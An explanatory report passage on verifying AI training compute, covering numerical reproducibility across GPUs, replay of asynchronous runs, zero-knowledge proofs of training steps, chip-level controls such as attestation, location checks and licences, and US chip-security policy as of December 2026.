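Training consists largely of long sums, and the parallelism layout determines their order. Tensor parallelism splits the sums inside a matrix multiplication among several chips, and data parallelism splits the sum that gives the gradient. Moving from two chips to four changes where the sums split, and the communication software may also combine the parts in a different order. A verifier who repeats a segment on a smaller cluster is therefore likely to get slightly different weights, even if the operator was honest.

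Changing the chip can change the result even when the order of operations stays the same. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs. The A100 gave about 0.002, which is correct, and the L40S gave 0. Donaghy and colleagues list other differences. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some hardware rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random number generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. The "deterministic mode" in most training software makes a computation repeatable on the same machine but doesn't make it match on another.

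Low-precision formats make a model's outputs more sensitive to GPU layout. In *CERTISUM*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of two, with everything else the same. This altered 18 times as many next-token predictions in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in 16-bit BF16. In both formats, repeated runs on two GPUs gave identical results, so the differences came from the layout rather than random noise.

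One reason is that MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale. If each chip forms blocks from its own slice of a matrix, changing the number of chips changes which values share a scale. The chips then start from different numbers and also add them in a different order.

Changing the chip maker had a larger effect. Over 200 steps of ordinary MXFP4 training, the loss on AMD and Nvidia chips typically differed by 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code, with peaks of 13% and 20%. A verifier repeating a short segment would see less drift because it would start from the operator's checkpoint. But the two makers' results already differed at the first step, so shorter segments can't eliminate the difference.

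### Making the arithmetic match

CertiSum, the repair that Rhyner and colleagues propose, makes the order of addition irrelevant. Before scaling, every MXFP4 value is a multiple of 0.5 and none is larger than 6. Counted in halves and ignoring signs, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of any two is a whole number no larger than 144. Chips usually add up the products in a 32-bit format that can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a and b are the two rows of whole numbers, and

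Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

then no partial sum needs rounding, and every order gives the same answer. If all the blocks shared one scale, a sum could contain more than 116,000 products before it reached this limit. In practice the scales differ. The smallest one sets the unit of counting, so values in blocks with large scales become much bigger whole numbers.

In a 200-step test on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than the 24 binary digits available. CertiSum collects a few statistics about each row as the chip converts it to 4 bits, uses them to confirm which results are exact, and recomputes the rest more slowly. It skips this check for attention and nearly all weight-gradient calculations, where the check rarely succeeds, and uses exact arithmetic from the start. It also forms blocks by their position in the whole matrix, so the blocks stay the same however the operator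 divides the matrix.

With CertiSum, the 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps with identical losses, weights and optimiser states on AMD and Nvidia chips. In another test on AMD chips, the team changed the layout four times during a run, and every result still matched a run on one GPU. At the larger input sizes, steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in a version without exact arithmetic, and at the smaller sizes they took up to 77.3% longer. At the larger sizes, CertiSum was still about as fast as ordinary BF16 training or faster, reaching up to 1.24 times its speed. An operator moving from 16-bit to 4-bit training could therefore adopt CertiSum and lose only part of the speed gained from the move.

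These tests were small, using at most four GPUs, and the team measured the extra time only on AMD hardware. The extra time also depends on the data. Switching from web text to computer code made steps 16% to 22% slower. The team didn't split any sums across GPUs when it compared AMD with Nvidia, so it has yet to test changing the chip maker and the way sums are divided at the same time. Other number formats would need their own versions of the method. Rhyner and colleagues expect Nvidia's NVFP4 to suit it, but 8-bit formats would need the slower arithmetic more often.

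OPEN-1B shows that a complete training run can be made exactly repeatable, though with much higher overhead. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on all supported hardware, including Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. It also fixes the order of the training data, which would otherwise change with the number of chips. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on a single machine.

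At the speed of one of the original H100s, repeating a step would take about 15 minutes, and repeating the whole run would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, so that together they cover the whole run. If enough volunteers take part and report honestly, this could catch a single false step, which random sampling would probably miss.

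The run was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than the same model in well-optimised software. The lower figure, for all 48 GPUs, excludes the time to hash the model at each step; with hashing, as in the actual run, the slowdown was about 6.7 times. The team also trained with 8-bit integers because exact 16-bit training would have been slower still, and ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than a conventional 16-bit run. Part of the slowdown arises because the design requires all machines to behave like the least capable one. The more kinds of accelerator a verifier wants to support, the more of their fast features the operator has to give up.

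Hawkeye, built by Badash and colleagues, requires no changes to the operator's training, and the verifier does the extra work. It runs specially chosen sums on a GPU to work out the order in which the chip adds, how many digits it keeps and when it rounds, then imitates that behaviour on a CPU. In tests on three generations of Nvidia GPU and three number formats (FP16, BF16 and FP8), it reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly every time.

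Hawkeye requires the verifier to know which GPU did the work, so for a run on mixed hardware the operator would have to record which chip did each part of the calculation. Each new generation of chips also needs its own tests, and Badash and colleagues did not test 4-bit formats or other makers' chips. Hawkeye reproduces only the matrix multiplications, so the verifier also needs to know how the software divided up the sums. Because CPUs are far slower than GPUs at this work, the method is better suited to settling a dispute about a few operations than to repeating long segments.

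### How close is close enough

A verifier can accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match, but it is difficult to choose a tolerance that honest operators can always meet and that leaves little room for other deviations. If each of n segments may be off by ε and the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total drift is about √n × ε. If the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to n × ε. For 10,000 segments, a verifier could expect honest noise to cause a drift of around 100ε, but the tolerance would allow up to 10,000ε. This estimate ignores the way training itself can amplify or correct errors.

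*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of setting the tolerance for each operation in a model, such as one matrix multiplication. The theoretical tolerance allows for the worst possible rounding, in which every error goes in the same direction. The empirical tolerance comes from running the operation on several types of GPU and recording how far the results differ. The empirical tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

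They then tried to change models' outputs without exceeding the limits. Up to 2.4% of these attempts succeeded under the theoretical limits and none under the empirical ones, even after the team made them three times looser. The empirical limits also produced no false alarms. When two parties disagree about a result, TAO has them repeatedly divide the calculation until they find the single operation in dispute, so nobody has to judge the whole model at once.

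TAO added only 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model. But Yao and colleagues tested it on inference, in 32-bit arithmetic, with models whose weights are public. Training repeats its calculations many thousands of times and feeds each result into the next, and the results of 4-bit arithmetic vary more between machines. A verifier would also have to measure the empirical limits again for each new chip and number format, and an operator using an untested chip might fail the check through no fault of its own.

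Exact matching can also fail honest operators, because chips occasionally produce a wrong number without any sign of a fault. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the rate at about one error for every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If such a run had 10,000 segments and each error fell in a different one, between 1% and 10% of the segments would fail an exact check. Checking 300 segments would then have at least a 95% chance of finding a mismatch in an honest run.

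The verifier should therefore investigate a mismatch before drawing a conclusion from it. With exact arithmetic, the verifier can trace the mismatch to the step and operation where it began, and a single wrong number looks different from a change of data. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing faults from deliberate changes as an open problem, partly because there is too little data on how such faults are distributed.

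| Method | Approach | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiSum | Makes 4-bit sums exact in any order | Steps 11.8–60.5% longer at larger input sizes | 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips |
| OPEN-1B | Fixes order and rounding on all hardware | 5.2–6.8 times the runtime | A full run, 1.6 billion parameters |
| Hawkeye | Imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor | Almost none for the operator | Matrix multiplication, three Nvidia generations |
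| TAO | Accepts differences within measured limits | 0.3% more time | Inference on four types of Nvidia GPU |

### Replaying an asynchronous run

Asynchronous training adds variation that better arithmetic can't remove. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchroniser merges whichever learner updates arrive in time, so the result depends on network delays and hardware failures. With eight learners, 255 combinations could contribute to a single merge, and each would lead to different weights.

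Google's team deals with this by recording an event tape, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. For each worker at each step, the tape records the progress that worker knew every other worker had made, along with token counts, failures and recoveries. During a replay, the workers follow the tape instead of the actual timing, so the same learners contribute to each merge with the same weighting, and each learner applies each update at the same point in its own training. The resulting weights are bit-for-bit identical to those of the original run. This presumably requires the same types of chip as the original run, since the tape doesn't control how chips round numbers.

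To replay only part of a run, the verifier also needs a suitable starting point. The learners are at different steps, so checkpoints saved independently might together describe a state the system was never in. The synchroniser avoids this by sending a marker with its messages. Each learner saves its state when the marker arrives, and the synchroniser saves any updates that were still on their way.

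Asynchrony could even make sampling easier. Between merges, a learner's results depend only on its starting state, its data and the fragments of the model it receives. A verifier could therefore re-run one learner's work on a cluster large enough for that learner, and check the merges separately on ordinary processors. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the operator would have to store the fragments, which add up to a full copy of the model every 24 steps in Google's setup.

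Google built the tape for debugging and for simulating failures, where nobody has a reason to falsify it. A verifier can't assume the tape is accurate, because the operator writes it and it helps determine the final weights. A successful replay shows that the tape, the data and the weights are consistent with each other, but not that the events recorded on the tape happened.

The verifier would first need to know when the operator wrote the tape. If the operator sends a hash of each new portion to an outside party during the run, it can't rewrite the tape afterwards. The verifier would also need evidence from a source the operator does not control. Network taps between sites could record when each fragment left and arrived, and fingerprint its contents. A tape would fail this test if it listed an update that no tap had recorded, or one that arrived before its sender had finished computing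 it.

The verifier needs to check recorded failures especially carefully, because when a learner is listed as offline, there is no training to re-run. If a run of 10²⁶ operations lost 12% of its time to failures, as happened with eight learners in Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, the chips could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁵ more operations in that time. Power meters or chip counters could show whether those chips were really idle, and the verifier could compare the failure rate with that of similar hardware elsewhere.

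Reinforcement learning raises a related difficulty, because the operator can't commit to text the model has yet to write. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the operator commit instead to the random seeds used to generate it. A verifier with the same weights and seeds could then regenerate the text, and recalculate its scores if they came from a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests.

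This works only if text generation is exactly repeatable, because one different token changes everything the model writes after it. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in groups of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers changed with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, 7 changed with BF16 in deterministic mode, and none changed with CertiSum.

### Proving a run without revealing it

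Repeating a segment means loading the model onto machines that the verifier also trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a short piece of data that lets a verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the inputs. For a training step, the operator would give the verifier hashes of the data and of the weights before and after the step, with a proof that the agreed procedure produces the new weights from the old weights and the data. The verifier would see only the hashes and the proof.

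Proof systems turn a calculation into a large set of equations, called constraints, over whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Arithmetic on these numbers is exact, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. GPUs round after nearly every operation, so most earlier systems first convert the model to whole numbers and then prove the converted calculation. This may be acceptable for showing that a model gave a certain answer, but it is not enough for training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips actually did.

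Representing the rounding in a proof takes a lot of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit multiplication and the addition that follows take about 90 constraints to represent. A single matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B would need about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At the speed they assume, a million constraints per second on each GPU, the proof would take 1,024 GPUs about 14 hours. Rounding also rules out the usual shortcut, which is to multiply both sides of an equation such as AB = C by a random list of numbers and check whether the results are equal, because rounding can make them differ even when C is correct.

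Earlier systems were therefore far from being able to prove frontier training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest needed up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Another could prove single fine-tuning steps for a model of that size, but only for a method that changes a small part of the weights. Baker and colleagues had estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

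Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this figure reflects the way earlier systems worked and is not a fundamental limit. In their design, the operator proves only what the verifier asks about:

1. Before training, the operator commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights. It then proves that it has carried out one training step on examples the verifier picks at random.
2. During training, the chips compute hashes of six sets of values in every layer at every step, and network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers.
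3. The verifier chooses a step and some of the numbers in it.
4. The operator repeats the step on its own GPUs and supplies the values in secret to the proof program.
5. The program confirms that the values match the earlier hashes and recalculates the chosen numbers, including their rounding.

The verifier's confidence comes from the same sampling formula as before. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, a verifier who checks 4,605 random entries will miss every error with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the verifier has a 37% chance of finding an error with the same number of checks.

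The operator could also prove a limit on total computation. Each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step),

and show that the total was still below a limit the operator had committed to at the start. The count would come from the calculation itself, so there would be no need to infer it from chip-hours and a guess about number formats. But it would cover only the declared run, like any result from re-execution.

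For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the team expects the scheme to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the GPUs deterministic, which added an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. That is far below OPEN-1B's slowdown because each chip only has to reproduce its own results, and the proof program imitates that type of chip. Each new chip type therefore needs a new piece of the program, which engineers currently write by hand. The estimate also leaves out tensor parallelism, where current deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%.

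Producing the proofs takes extra compute. The team estimates that a sampled proof of one whole training step would need about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. That is around 260 times as much GPU time as Meta's original 6.2-second step on 16,384 chips. The team expects verification with a mix of challenges to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Proving 300 whole steps would take much more compute, occupying the same GPUs for about three months.

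The word "possible" in the paper's title refers to a design, not a working system. The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and lists 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. The team's target is a model with a million parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it says that a fundamental obstacle at that scale would mean redesigning the whole protocol. The approach therefore looks much more practical than it did when 500,000 was the best available estimate, but it still depends on a step that no one has demonstrated.

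The design also covers only one part of how companies now train models, the pretraining of dense models. It leaves mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres for later. In a run across several sites, different parties may control the links between them, and the verifier would have to reconcile records from taps whose clocks disagree. The design also assumes that the inputs to a step fully determine the traffic on each link. In an asynchronous run, traffic also depends on timing, so the operator would have to commit to an event tape as well, and the verifier would again need independent evidence that the tape was true.

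## Controls built into the chips

Inspectors can re-run a segment of training or check a proof of a training step only if the operator has declared the work. A control built into the chip stays with it wherever it is used, so it could also cover small sites and undeclared work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and off-switches, are the least developed.

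### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or what it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The maker fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
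4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

Nvidia already offers a free, optional monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that checks chips in this way daily or on demand. Nvidia's servers do the comparison and return a pass or a fail. The service monitors three generations of chip, but attestation works only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 supports attestation through a separate security feature, according to Ansari, so the limitation comes partly from the service.

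A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, whatever training method the operator uses, but not whether the chip is training a model. To establish that, the chip would also have to attest to the code it runs, and the verifier would have to work out what the code does. Baker and colleagues list working out what the code does as an unsolved problem when the operator may have written it to mislead. Ansari, citing an older source, also notes that the H100's protected mode did not cover work shared among several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

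Attestation could still support other methods. Detectors that identify training from a chip's power and temperature counters need readings that the operator can't alter, and a chip with trustworthy firmware could sign those readings.

### Location from signal delay

A location check adds a stopwatch to the exchange. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most

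d = v × T / 2,

where T is the round-trip time and v the signal speed. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so with 2 milliseconds for each direction the chip is within 400 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, and get 600 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

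A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the host computer can add delay. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to where the chips should be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used 167 landmarks, placed one GPU within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. Another test narrowed a B200's position to 44 km.

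A location check that places a chip within a radius of 44 km can usually identify the country but not the building. The circle covers about 6,000 square kilometres, so the check can't distinguish one cluster of 1,000 chips from 100 rooms of ten chips each spread across that area. It can therefore support a chip registry but not enforce a limit on the size of a site.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary location check has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own, based on communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The check does not depend on the training algorithm, the number format or how often sites exchange updates. The chip must be online, however, so the check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also relies on the chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart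 warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both estimates cite the same earlier study. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that measuring signal delays always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and it thinks the shortcomings of the signal-delay method have had too little attention.

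### Licences that expire

An operating licence would make a chip stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission to run. Ansari describes a detailed design by the researcher James Petrie:

1. The chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip sends a fresh random number to the authority.
3. If the authority is satisfied that the operator is following the rules, it signs the number.
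4. The chip checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and tops up the allowance.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops working properly.

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of copies of this circuit across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 copies would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. RAND describes a milder version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks, but that scheme protects Intel's revenue and did not have to withstand a hostile government.

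Licensed AI chips are only a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another four years.

An allowance measured in operations would limit training however the operator arranged it. Suppose the authority grants each H100 10²¹ operations a month, roughly what the chip can do in 29 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. A thousand chips could then perform at most 10²⁴ operations a month, whether they were in one hall or at 60 sites, and whether or not they were synchronized. But inference would use up the same allowance, so the authority would still have to find out what the chips had been used for. The authority would also need a rule on number formats, as it would for any count of operations.

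### Sealed chips with programmable rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a guard next to the accelerator. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The system would work in four stages:

1. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's instructions and the data going in and out.
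2. It compares them with rules stored in its firmware, and can block what the rules forbid.
3. It signs claims about the work, such as the number of operations or the hash of the training data.
4. If sensors detect tampering, the system wipes its secrets, including the signing key. It could also blow tiny fuses that disable the accelerator permanently.

The devices could authenticate one another and combine their records, so a claim could cover a run spread over many sites.

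FlexHEGs are also still proposals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the guard into new accelerators and adding guard devices to existing ones. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one retrofitted version in under two years. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the idea as lacking a working prototype. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through the guard would slow the chip. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

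A FlexHEG would work for new training methods only if its rules covered them. A rule that restricts fast links, like the fixed set, would miss low-communication training, as would a rule that checks for a gradient exchange at every step. A limit on total operations across all the devices would still apply. Because the rules are in firmware, a verifier could replace an outdated one without replacing the chips, but it would first have to notice the problem and get the other parties to agree.

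| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Scattered or asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | In commercial use | No effect |
| Location check | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a product | No effect |
| Operating licence | Proposed | A limit on total operations still works |
| FlexHEG | Proposed | Depends on the rule |

### Older chips, new makers and mixed runs

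All four mechanisms are easier to add to future chips than to those already sold. Rahman worked out the cheapest hardware for secretly training a model across small sites, and every configuration used A100s, H100s or GH200s. These chips all predate Blackwell, so they can't use attestation in Nvidia's monitoring service. In the scenario for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the operator buys 31,250 A100s because they are cheap, plentiful and have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

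Verifiers have some options for older chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines signal delays with a fingerprint of the individual chip, and its test included a V100, a 2017 model without the usual attestation features. The method suits cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative one can refuse to run it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that needs no electronics. A regulator would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of an owner's chips were missing, requests for 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The method works only for chips that the regulator has on record. Serial numbers can also be forged, so inspectors would need another way to confirm a chip's identity.

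New chip makers pose a different problem, because a verifier has to trust whoever put the key in the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that participating states require location checks and other features in new chips, which they can do because they make all the most advanced ones. A maker outside the agreement could leave the features out, and one inside it might have a conflict of interest if it also trains models. For example, Google designs its own accelerators and trains models on them, so a verifier relying on an attestation from one of those chips would ultimately be trusting the company it is checking.

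When a training run mixes chip generations, every new chip could pass its checks while older chips that report nothing push the run over its limit. A chip registry has the same gap. A FlexHEG rule could forbid an accelerator from exchanging data with any device that can't identify itself. But Decoupled DiLoCo's synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, so those would need secure identities too. The rule would also stop honest operators from using their older hardware.

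### Accelerators beyond Nvidia's GPUs

Several alternatives to Nvidia's chips are already used at large scale. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which it also rents to other companies. Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centres, and Anthropic is a major user. The main difficulty for verification is that Google and Amazon both design the chips and run the data centres, so neither sales records nor attestations come from an independent party.

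Huawei's Ascend chips challenge the assumption that every important chipmaker is based in a cooperating state. Chinese companies use them for both training and inference, and Huawei makes up for the lower speed of each chip by linking hundreds together. American law can require Nvidia to include a feature in chips sold abroad, but it can't make Huawei add one. A treaty would need China to impose matching requirements and let other countries check that they are met.

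Wafer-scale chips are in commercial use on a smaller scale. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3 has about 900,000 small cores, and much of the traffic that would otherwise pass between chips stays on the wafer, where network taps can't observe it and limits on connections between chips don't apply. The wafer has only 44 GB of memory, but during training the weights can be stored in separate units and streamed in as needed. A rule that counted only the memory on the wafer would therefore badly underestimate the size of model the chip could train.

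Inference-only chips, such as those Groq developed to serve finished models quickly, are also in commercial use. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting work early on chips that can do only selected kinds of AI work. A chip that really couldn't train models would need less monitoring, which could help a verifier. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where inference-only chips could generate the text while a much smaller group of ordinary accelerators updated the weights. A register that left out inference-only chips could then miss most of the computation in a training run.

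Analogue and photonic processors are mainly laboratory devices or early products, and no developer has reported training a frontier model on either. Many analogue designs store each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory element. A voltage across the element produces a current equal to the voltage times the weight, and a shared wire adds the currents together. Because the elements are noisy and drift over time, two runs of the same computation could differ far more than on digital chips, so verification by re-execution would have to tolerate much larger differences. Compute would also be harder to count, because California's SB 53 measures it in integer and floating-point operations, and a multiplication by electric current is arguably neither.

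Photonic processors do part of the arithmetic with light. If they eventually use much less energy per multiplication, a verifier who estimated computation from power-meter readings would greatly underestimate it. Optical links, already common in data centres, are a separate technology that only carries data between ordinary chips.

### US policy in December 2026

The main American proposal for built-in controls is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sold abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but regular audits at the buyer's site would also qualify, so the bill could become law without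 adding any new function to a chip. It also applies only to chips in foreign countries, so it would not help another state check training inside the United States.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

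The Chip Security Act's best chance is the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by October. In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Act. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not settled the matter by then.

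A separate rule on remote access is already in force. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

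The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (speed multiplied by bit length). An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". This accounts for scattered hardware far better than the executive order did. It could cover sites that train one model with DiLoCo, since they share a task and hold copies of the same weights. But these sites work independently most of the time, so a lawyer could argue that they are not a unified whole. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting sites together to be major issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The rule requires no new chip features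 and relies on what suppliers know about their customers.

### Objections and replies

Any built-in control adds something for an attacker to target. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, and that a flaw in cryptography built into the hardware may mean replacing the chip. With operating licences, anyone who stole the authority's signing key could keep banned chips running. Ansari argues that the controls do not have to be unbreakable if inspectors can see signs of tampering, as with the seals on nuclear material. This argument is convincing only for chips that inspectors can find and visit.

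Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Baker and colleagues largely agree. They treat features inside chips as one of six layers of verification and warn that the security problems are severe, especially if the verifier doesn't trust the supplier.

Privacy objections depend on who receives the location data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. That may satisfy customers under a domestic law, but a rival state in a treaty would want its own evidence. Sharing location data with that state need not reveal a secret site if the position is accurate only to tens of kilometres.

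An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's findings count against the first claim, at least for occasional checks. The second claim is correct, which is why the United States needed a separate rule on remote access.

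Sovereignty is a more serious objection to licences than to attestation or location checks, which only provide information. Whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's data centres during a dispute, and Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering. One reply is to require approval from a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has worked out the details, and a state outside the majority would still depend on the others to keep its computers running.

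Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip contains more controls than its maker admits. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia has said that its monitoring software contains no kill switch, according to Wccftech, but a buyer can't tell what is in the chip by reading the software. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the location servers, so that chip makers would not be policing their own customers. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of the security circuits and comparing them with scans of finished chips, but nobody can yet make that comparison reliably.

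## How fast the infrastructure and the verification tools are changing

A chip control that takes years to design and years more to reach most chips is useful only if training still depends on those chips by then. Several of the trends that will decide this are well measured, but researchers' estimates of the most important one, the rate at which training becomes more efficient, differ by a factor of about 20.

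### Growth at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table lists this with the research group's other measurements.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range or recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5× | Average since 2020 |
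| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | No range given |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 2.3× to 5.1× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | About 6× in 2023 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× |

The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. No site on Epoch AI's list exceeded 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Four did by the end of May 2026, and Epoch AI projected that seven would by the end of the year. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

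These projections are firmer than most because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes planned sites only once construction has started. Delays are still common. After 2028, the projections rest almost entirely on trend lines, some of which cannot last until 2036. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $276 trillion in ten years, more than the world's annual output. Growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

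### Decentralised runs against the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both kept growing at their current rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030. It expected the networks to run short of chips rather than bandwidth.

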